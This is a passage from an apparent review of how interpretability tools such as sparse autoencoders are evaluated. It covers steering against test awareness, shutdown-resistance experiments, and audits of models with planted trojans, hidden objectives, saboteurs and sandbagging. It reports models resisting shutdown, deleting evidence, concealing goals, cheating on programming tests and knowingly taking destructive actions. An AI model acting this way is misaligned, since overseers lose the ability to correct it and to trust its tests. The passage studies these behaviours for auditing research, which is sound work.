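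Nanda replied that the decision to cut back was based on many pieces of evidence, including several failed applications and well-known technical flaws, and argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them. Nanda also defended the task, saying that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so a tool that does this badly is less valuable whatever the reason. Nanda would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Nanda agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

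Marks then argued that some of this evidence should count against other interpretability methods as well as SAEs. When an obvious method from outside interpretability does better on a task, the task needed interpretability less than people thought. Marks includes linear probes among these outside methods when they are used only as classifiers. On this view, the harmful-request result is a reason to expect less from interpretability on similar tasks, rather than to prefer another interpretability method to SAEs.

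Another commenter pointed out that the test started with a human concept and looked for it inside the model. A linear probe learns directly from examples of that concept, so it should be hard to beat. The model may use a slightly different concept of harm. An SAE feature that captured the model's version would score worse on the benchmark but might better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict a refusal from the first part of a prompt.

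This objection is a convincing defence of SAEs as a way to study models. It doesn't help someone who needs to block harmful requests, because a linear probe was almost perfect and needed fewer resources.

### Finding concepts nobody has specified

*Position*, a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to reconcile the good and bad results. In some tasks, people know the concept and give it to the method, as when they ask it to detect harmful intent or to steer a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge. In others, they want the method to find a concept they don't know. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks with known concepts, and that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown ones. For example, auditors could use them to look for unexpected concepts that bias a model's decisions, and medical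 researchers could use them to look for patterns in records that predict patients' health.

Google DeepMind has come to a similar view. One of its examples began as a study of why models make up facts. Researchers using SAEs found features that seemed to be active only for people or things the model knew facts about, or only for those it didn't. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about things it didn't know, or say "I don't know" to simple questions it could normally answer. This effect on refusals is good evidence that the discovery was real, because the researchers had found the features without any reference to refusals. It would be weaker evidence if they had searched for a vector that interferes with whether a model answers, since such vectors are easy to find.

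The division between known and unknown concepts has exceptions. Google DeepMind mentions a study in which SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, a known concept, although they did worse on English-only data.

Simple baselines can also be used for discovery. In another project that Google DeepMind describes, researchers investigated how models that reason at length differ from the models they started as. By comparing only the two models' output probabilities for each word, they found that the big differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders its approach. They then built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

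The results on the faulty datasets are harder to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues found that linear probes could reveal the stray full stops and the wrong grammar labels, but they checked this after noticing the problems through SAE features. Confirming a known fault with a simple tool is easier than discovering it. These cases show that SAEs weren't necessary, but not that someone with only a linear probe would have noticed the faults as quickly.

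In a reply to Marks, a member of the Google DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without being told what to look for. SAEs may be useful for generating hypotheses about a model, but it's unclear whether they do this better than methods that don't need access to the model's internals or an expensive training run. Marks accepted the comparison but thought that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unanticipated problems, and that more comes from known problems that people can't isolate with data.

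### A model that recognised its tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested presents such a problem. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes how Lindsey's team tried to get around this with steering vectors.

The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model was an assistant at a company and had been leaking the company's techniques to students. A scan was about to expose this, but the model could first delete the evidence during a maintenance period when nothing was logged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. But in over 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test.

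Anthropic's researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, for example:

v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")

where h is the list of activations at the last token. While the model responded to a scenario, they subtracted a multiple of the vector from its activations at every token.

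All 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often. With most of them, it misbehaved either never or 1–5% of the time, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The researchers also tried ten random SAE features at the same strength. These reduced the remarks about testing by less and produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the result.

Google DeepMind presents this as a success for working with model internals and says that subtracting the vector revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. That was the highest rate among 14 vectors, and it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Lindsey's warning against choosing a vector by how much misbehaviour it produces applies here. Every vector reduced the model's remarks about testing, so an auditor would need some other reason to trust the one that gave 8% over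 one that gave 0%.

Google DeepMind also says that the original tests measured the model's awareness of being tested instead of its alignment. Anthropic concludes more cautiously that the model's good behaviour depended partly on this awareness. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the model's rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. On a test about financial crimes, the steered model's rate stayed at zero. Anthropic takes these results as a sign that the newer model really was better behaved.

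The harder problem is that a vector might cause the misbehaviour it seems to reveal. Suppose v is the sum of two directions, one for "this is a test" and one for "behave ethically". Subtracting v would weaken both, so the model would behave worse even if it would never have misbehaved in a real situation. The random features don't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to contain much of the ethical one.

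Anthropic says it can't rule out this explanation but considers it less likely, because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the SAE features don't seem to represent ethics. This argument is more persuasive for the prompts than for the features, because one of the features was labelled "Rationalism and AI safety", and discussions of AI safety are full of examples of AI systems behaving well or badly. Google DeepMind also doubts that the vector induced the behaviour but says researchers should check for this. The financial-crimes test is slightly reassuring, since a vector that simply made the model less ethical might have had some effect there too.

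In the scenario about the leaked techniques, the steered model deleted the files without first reasoning about whether it should, which was unusual for this kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests two other possible explanations, that steering pushed the model into taking whatever actions were available or that it damaged the model's reasoning somewhat.

A direct check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers can steer a model like that and see whether it then behaves as it was trained to behave outside tests.

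The case also doesn't fully meet the standard of beating a baseline, because Anthropic compared its vectors with random features and unsteered models, but not with rewritten scenarios. Google DeepMind can't think of a method it would expect to do better than steering. It makes the good argument that tests are hard to make realistic when models can recognise text written by other models.

The case does not clearly support SAEs either. According to Google DeepMind, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, which takes minutes to make, although the team would have expected SAEs to help with such an abstract concept. But in a separate set of longer audits, the "Fake or suspicious content" feature was one of at least two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that feature because it became more active on alignment tests during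 training. The SAE therefore helped them find a relevant feature, even if a pair of prompts was at least as good for steering.

### When reading the model's reasoning was enough

Google DeepMind's investigation of shutdown resistance, described earlier, relied on reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and changing the prompt. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the numbers.

Asking for the next maths problem would trigger the shutdown. With the original instructions, the model asked for the problem straight away in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The team counted everything else as a failure to comply, including harmless actions such as trying to submit answers early, so the other 93% weren't all sabotage. When the prompt warned the model that it might be shut down and told it to allow this, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, the model's reasoning always mentioned finishing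 the task or not losing its work. Compliance reached 100% only with the instruction that put shutdown first.

Compliance with shutdown stayed at 100% when the team told the model that it would also be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have triggered any survival instinct. It also stayed at 100% when the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, leaving it nothing to protect. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each. The true failure rate is therefore probably below about 0.3%, though only for this prompt and this situation.

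The control in which the model had already finished is the most informative, because a model that wanted to survive for its own sake should resist shutdown even when it has no work left. But the team doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival, and thinks the scenario is too sensitive to wording to measure one. Suspicion of being tested complicates this case too. The model wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it didn't comply with the original instructions, and in 89% of the failures that followed the advance warning.

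One commenter on the post thought the explanation missed what was worrying. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, the commenter argued, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is reasoning in exactly the way safety researchers fear, even if a strong instruction overrides that reasoning. One of the investigators replied that protecting one particular task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the narrower explanation is enough to account for the results. The commenter doubted the distinction, since the same reasoning would apply to many other tasks.

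Later experiments suggest that the fix doesn't always work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a 2026 paper, reports over 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Resistance varied greatly between models, and small changes to the prompt affected it. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important instructions. Google DeepMind also notes that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with its clarified wording.

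The investigation still explained the behaviour well enough to predict how to change it, and it took very little effort. An interpretability method could prove useful by showing whether the model also has a deeper motive, but nobody has yet used one to do this in this case.

### Audits in 2026

Anthropic has continued to use interpretability to examine models before release. A later system card describes steering a model to reduce its awareness of being tested, across several kinds of test, including tests for deception and flattery. Anthropic also tried to estimate how often the model suspects a test without mentioning it, and compared the internals of different models.

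Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Overview*, an online digest of the card, the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from one large audit. The digest's page on *White-Box Interpretability* describes emotion vectors, which the researchers made by comparing activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Steering towards positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones made it take fewer. If this result holds up, auditors would have struggled to guess it from the model's behaviour alone.

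The auditors also used a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. It can make things up, so they gave more weight to ideas that recurred in its descriptions across different positions in a text. An idea that recurs is less likely to be a random error, but this check wouldn't catch a mistake that the tool makes consistently.

Two more cards from 2026 illustrate what the methods contribute. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that its awareness of being tested has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. This helps in deciding how far to trust the other tests. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses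 indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This awareness matters in practice because clearer instructions may help a model that doesn't know it is breaking a rule, but a model that breaks one knowingly has a different problem. However, the finding is a claim about the model's internal state, and there is no known correct answer to check it against.

Reading text also remains important. Google DeepMind read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training and found apparent frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading", and some awareness of being tested. Google included some of these findings in its safety report on the model. The work required people with a good sense of what to look for, but no SAEs or steering vectors.

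Auditors checking a model before release use every tool they have, so their reports can show that interpretability contributed to a finding, but not that they would have missed the finding without it. Testing that would require giving one team of auditors access to a model's internals, withholding it from another team, and comparing what they found.

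## What do tests with a planted secret measure?

Auditors who examine a new model can't tell how much they have missed, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw, a secret or a goal in a model, then giving the model to testers who don't know what was planted. The testers' job resembles a real audit, but the researchers know the answer and can check the testers' findings against it.

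That answer covers the model's behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. Stephen Casper's group, for example, retrained an image classifier to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas, by changing the labels on some of its training pictures. The researchers therefore know that "fork" is the right answer when a tester asks what makes the network wrongly answer "cicada", but they don't know how the network gets from a fork to that answer. It might detect prongs, shiny metal, or the kind of table forks usually lie on. It made the planted mistake on only 31% of the test images, so it can't be following the rule "if there is a fork, answer cicada".

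A tester who says "fork" passes, even if their account of the network's internal steps is completely wrong. InterpBench could mark such an account wrong because it trained the internal steps as well as the answers.

### Trojans in an image classifier

A planted fault like this is called a trojan. The model gives a wrong output when the input contains a trigger and behaves normally otherwise. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Casper compared trojans to a more serious danger, a model that behaves well throughout training and testing but badly when some unusual trigger appears. Ordinary test data won't reveal either problem unless it happens to contain the trigger.

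Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in one classifier, four of each of three types:

- Patches, such as a smiley emoji pasted into the picture, which worked 92–98% of the time.
- Styles, such as redrawing the whole picture in the texture of jelly beans, which worked 82–100% of the time.
- Natural objects, such as a fork or a doughnut, which worked 31–43% of the time.

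To plant each patch or style, the researchers altered one training image in 3,000, and for each object they relabelled about one in 1,500. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers first tried 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch, which gave the methods a large advantage. A good map should have highlighted the patch. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

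Someone looking for an unknown trojan wouldn't have those images, so Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that create images from scratch, two of them new. Roughly, such a method adjusts a picture until the classifier labels it "cicada". If the result looks like a fork, a person may be able to identify the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

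None of the nine methods let people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for styles. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most successful methods came from research on fooling classifiers rather than explaining them.

A real investigator has no list of eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs. Even so, they don't consider failure on their benchmark clear evidence that a tool is worthless, because they used only 12 trojans and one kind of question.

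They then turned the benchmark into a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two challenges. In the first, entrants had to beat the best earlier method, with which people had identified 49% of the trojans, and a team led by Jieun Yun set a new record. In the second, entrants could use any means to find four more object triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson each found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two other entries found three, and one found only the spoon. Style triggers remained hard to find.

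Both entries that found everything compared the classifier with an ordinary one that had no trojans. Nicolson's method, for instance, looked for concepts that affected the altered classifier's answer more than the ordinary one's. The rules allowed this, but an auditor who suspects a fault arose during normal training may have no clean copy to compare with.

### The audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a goal instead of a trigger. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated systems that grade a model's answers during training. A model with this objective gives the answers it predicts will score well, even where the scoring is mistaken. Part of the training used invented documents, and part taught the model to conceal its objective.

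An objective is harder to identify than a trigger, because testers may notice several odd habits without realising that the habits serve one purpose. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted, and three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

SAEs contributed to this success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features became active, and that SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. Other techniques from the same study need no access to the model's internals, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The idea is that training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as the assistant, so it may reveal the secret when it writes as someone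 else. Because the teams used several techniques, the result shows that SAEs can help find a planted goal, but not how much they helped.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind admires the study but objects that the testers had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the obviously suspicious ones that had planted the goal. Some solutions therefore amounted to "a fancy semantic search", that is, a search for text by its meaning. A tester can do this with an SAE by finding a feature that is active when the model behaves oddly, then reading the training documents on which it is most active.

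Searching the training data is fair, since a developer auditing its own model has that data too. But if a goal arose by accident, the training data probably wouldn't include a set of documents explaining it. The objection also suggests giving testers an ordinary search tool for the same data, as a baseline, to see whether they do as well without SAEs.

Games with human testers are hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had AI agents play the same game. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

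Most of these tests measure how often testers find a fault that exists, but not how often they report one that doesn't. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models to check for false alarms. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

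### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Researchers call a tool white-box if it uses a model's internals and black-box if it uses only the text that goes in and comes out. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared the two on models that made use of some knowledge but denied having it. They trained three kinds:

- A model that gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
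- A model that followed an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, without ever revealing what the instruction was.
- A model whose advice always suited a user of one particular gender, although it denied knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, guessed the secret from one of the tested model's answers and the output of one tool. The white-box tools included SAEs and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

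When the answers contained indirect clues, such as hints about the word, both tools improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. Cywiński and colleagues also took the same readings from the original models, before planting any secrets. These readings didn't help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This is good evidence that the tools detected the planted knowledge rather than just giving the auditor more to read.

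The researchers then asked the models directly for their secrets. The best technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and having the model write the user's message both succeeded over 90% of the time when the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's gender. White-box tools did better than reading the answer, but not nearly as well as these two techniques. A model can refuse to answer a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of the secret.

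No technique did well on direct questions about the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

In an earlier draft, white-box tools were far more effective at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models in that draft on a few hundred conversations, all about the secret, which biased the activations towards it. When they retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated conversations mixed in, much of the white-box tools' success disappeared. The secret was the same, so the earlier success had depended on how they planted it.

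### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to test tools on a range of planted behaviours and planting methods. The 14 behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each one in a 70-billion-weight Llama model in two ways, by training the model on example conversations that showed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it.

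Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. One had the models imitate answers that did not reveal the secret, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any was right. The table gives some of the average success rates.

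| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts so that the agent doesn't have to. It made a large difference because agents often didn't use a tool well on their own. In two thirds of the runs where agents could have the model continue raw text, they never did.

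White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools, and whether they helped depended on how the model had been trained. On models trained with documents and the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

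SAEs gave little benefit on average for any type of model, but they helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. It used the SAE's features about AI governance to decide what to ask about. With two of the black-box tools that had a helper, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

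In another case, the SAE's output contained relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. Features about the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench's scores therefore measure the tool and the agent together, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same SAE. *Pando* criticizes AuditBench for giving the agent SAE results on only 50 fixed prompts, which is another reason not to treat these scores as the limit of what SAEs can do.

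The answer key is also incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the faults the original Llama model already had, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail because nobody had planted it.

Black-box tools don't always perform best. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 auditing game, auditors with only black-box access couldn't identify the models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). A sandbagging model gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability, so its text may contain few clues.

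### Traces left by the planting

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, explain why planted behaviours can be unrealistically easy to find. They studied 33 narrowly trained models, including 20 that they had taught false facts themselves, for instance about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and calculated

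d = average of ( h(after training) − h(before training) )

where h is the list of activations at one of the first five positions in a passage. The passages had nothing to do with cakes, yet when the researchers converted d into words, they got words such as "culinary". When they added d to the model's activations, the model wrote recipes in reply to unrelated requests. An AI agent with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

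Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes makes all of them easier to predict, and there are no other documents for it to make harder. In support of this, removing the push made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated data into the training mostly removed the traces, though the models sometimes learned the planted behaviour less well.

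Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training methods more systematically. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk alone might make a model easier to interpret. Most of the tools they tried compared a model with its earlier version, before the quirk was planted.

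The results still varied greatly with the training method, and the methods ranked differently from one quirk to another. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. For activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it lowered accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. One of the more realistic training methods inserted the quirk into data from the model's original training, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. SAEs produced so little usable information that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

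The oracles identified quirks even less often in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. They succeeded 16.3% of the time with these models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used for direct training, which is unnatural in style, leaves a signature that models don't pick up when they see only another model's ordinary answers.

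Planting a secret can also make a model harder to interpret by damaging it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the models that *Pando* had trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. On a standard test of conversation, these models scored 86% as high as the original model. Some gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, which puts black-box tools at a disadvantage.

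Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on the same rules with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another instead of copying a fixed answer. The models recovered much of their general ability, and the logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule in those that recovered most. In 19 of the models from Szablewski's group, the logit lens also did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These correlations in small models don't establish that the damage itself hid the behaviour.

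This finding weakens one of *Pando*'s arguments for artificial tests. *Pando* accepts that its models are unrealistic but argues that failures are still informative, because a method that struggles in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. If the models were damaged in a way that made them harder to interpret, the setting was less favourable than it seemed.

Wang and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to average the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

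W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(planted)

With q = 1, the model has the full planted behaviour and all the damage. Lowering q reduces the damage but also weakens the behaviour, so researchers look for a value that keeps enough of the behaviour. They used this method on models with biases that a medical model might pick up by accident, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women.

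### Are planted behaviours realistic enough?

Most of these researchers expect natural faults to be harder to find than planted ones. Cywiński and colleagues planted each secret in a single round of training, and they note that a secret that emerged over several stages might be spread more widely through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about AuditBench. Their expectation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the comparison requires natural faults that somebody already understands.

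Google DeepMind's team replies that planted behaviours are "far from perfect" but good enough for useful projects, and wants more research on finding their flaws and improving them. The team prefers planting one specific property in a model to trying to imitate a misaligned future model in every respect. It is more cautious about using models with planted properties for open-ended exploration, because researchers could easily end up studying quirks of the training that don't occur elsewhere.

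The reply is fairly convincing for comparisons between tools. A comparison needs less realism than an estimate of how often an audit would succeed, because anything that makes a model easier to audit with every tool doesn't change their ranking. But readable traces in the activations help only white-box tools, and a model that can no longer hold a conversation especially hinders black-box ones. A ranking from models all trained the same way could therefore be an effect of the training. Szablewski and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways.

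AuditBench shows how much the training method matters. On models trained with invented documents, having the model continue raw text with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models trained with example conversations and KTO, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chatting alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

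## Do the two kinds of test agree?

A method might find the right circuit in a known network but not help with a practical task, or it might help with the task despite giving a wrong explanation. Few researchers have run both kinds of test on the same methods, so it's hard to tell how often the results disagree. Most of the direct evidence concerns SAEs, because researchers can test them on artificial activations made from features they chose.

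### Known features and random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs both ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). For the ground-truth test, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these features in varying amounts. Every SAE had room for exactly 3,200 features and used about 20 at a time, so its settings matched the way the data was made.

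They measured reconstruction by

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the SAE) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

In the more realistic version of the data, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. High explained variance is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features.

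Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that could learn much less. In one baseline, they fixed the feature directions at random. In another, they fixed at random the weights that determine when each feature is active. In the last, they let the directions move during training, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

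The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of a small Gemma 2 model. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tasks, which include identifying someone's profession or a text's language. The editing task is to change one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language its people speak.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Random directions | Random activation weights | Directions kept near random |
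|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

A language model also rated how well short descriptions fit the features, and here too the best baseline came close to the trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against their 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs themselves.

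Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on picking the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline did as well as the trained SAEs on all of them. Across two language models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-feature probing and editing. The baseline that tied on editing was also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point, so training can still change it a lot. The baselines with fully random parts did clearly worse at editing.

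But using random directions lowers an SAE's single-feature probing score by only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

TopK's advantage disappeared on the real model, where its baselines were about as competitive as those of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded on artificial data because the setting was simplified. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that TopK does find better features and the practical scores are too crude to show it.

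### Checking practical scores against known features

Researchers can test the practical scores by running the practical tasks on artificial activations, so that the answer key and the task score come from the same data. Chanin (2026) did this with 35 SAEs of five designs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He measured how closely each SAE's features matched the true ones, then calculated the rank correlation between this match and the SAE's score on each task. The correlation is 1 if the two measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

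Probing agreed fairly well with the answer key, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the kind of question and how many features the probe could use. But the easier questions were too easy to distinguish between SAEs. When the probe could use 16 features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on them, although the SAEs' match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The score based on SHIFT did much worse. It measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers remove the N features most closely tied to the unwanted cue. Its correlation with the answer key was 0.65 when N was 10, −0.15 when N was 100 and −0.64 when N was 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE out of the true features, which scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones even when N was 10. One likely reason is that a perfect SAE can represent the cue with a single feature, so removing ten also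 removes nine harmless ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using this score. The finding doesn't count against the original SHIFT, in which people chose the features.

Chanin's artificial data came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 true features. Some features can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Several patterns from real language models also appeared on this data. Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite poor reconstruction, and linear probes again beat SAEs at detecting features. The probes had an average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE.

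In Google DeepMind's harmful-request experiment, SAEs may have done worse than a linear probe because harmful intent is too complicated for them to capture. But SAEs can do worse even when the concepts are simple, as they do in SynthSAEBench, where every concept is a single direction.

Ground-truth tests can also disagree with each other. When Korznikov and colleagues tried their four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last instead of first. They used different training settings and a different measure of recovery, so the two results may both be correct, but a reader who saw only one would think the ranking was more settled than it is.

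### Interpretable features and steering

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compared how interpretable an SAE is with how well it steers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions of features predicted when those features were active, and usefulness by AxBench's steering score.

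They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Across the 4,005 possible pairs of SAEs, τ was about 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if interpretability and steering were unrelated. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and absent for those that used many features at once.

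Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's next-word probabilities when amplified. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier way of choosing features. Among these features, the correlation fell to about zero.

The interpretability score in this study is a judge's rating, not a measure of whether an SAE recovered a known mechanism. Heap and colleagues found that such ratings are often similar for trained and random networks. The weak correlation therefore can't show whether ground-truth tests predict practical success, though it is a reason not to choose SAEs for steering by how readable their features are. Even this weak correlation may arise partly because a wrong feature description can lower both scores, since the steering judge looks for the concept that the description names.

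### Locating a fact and changing it

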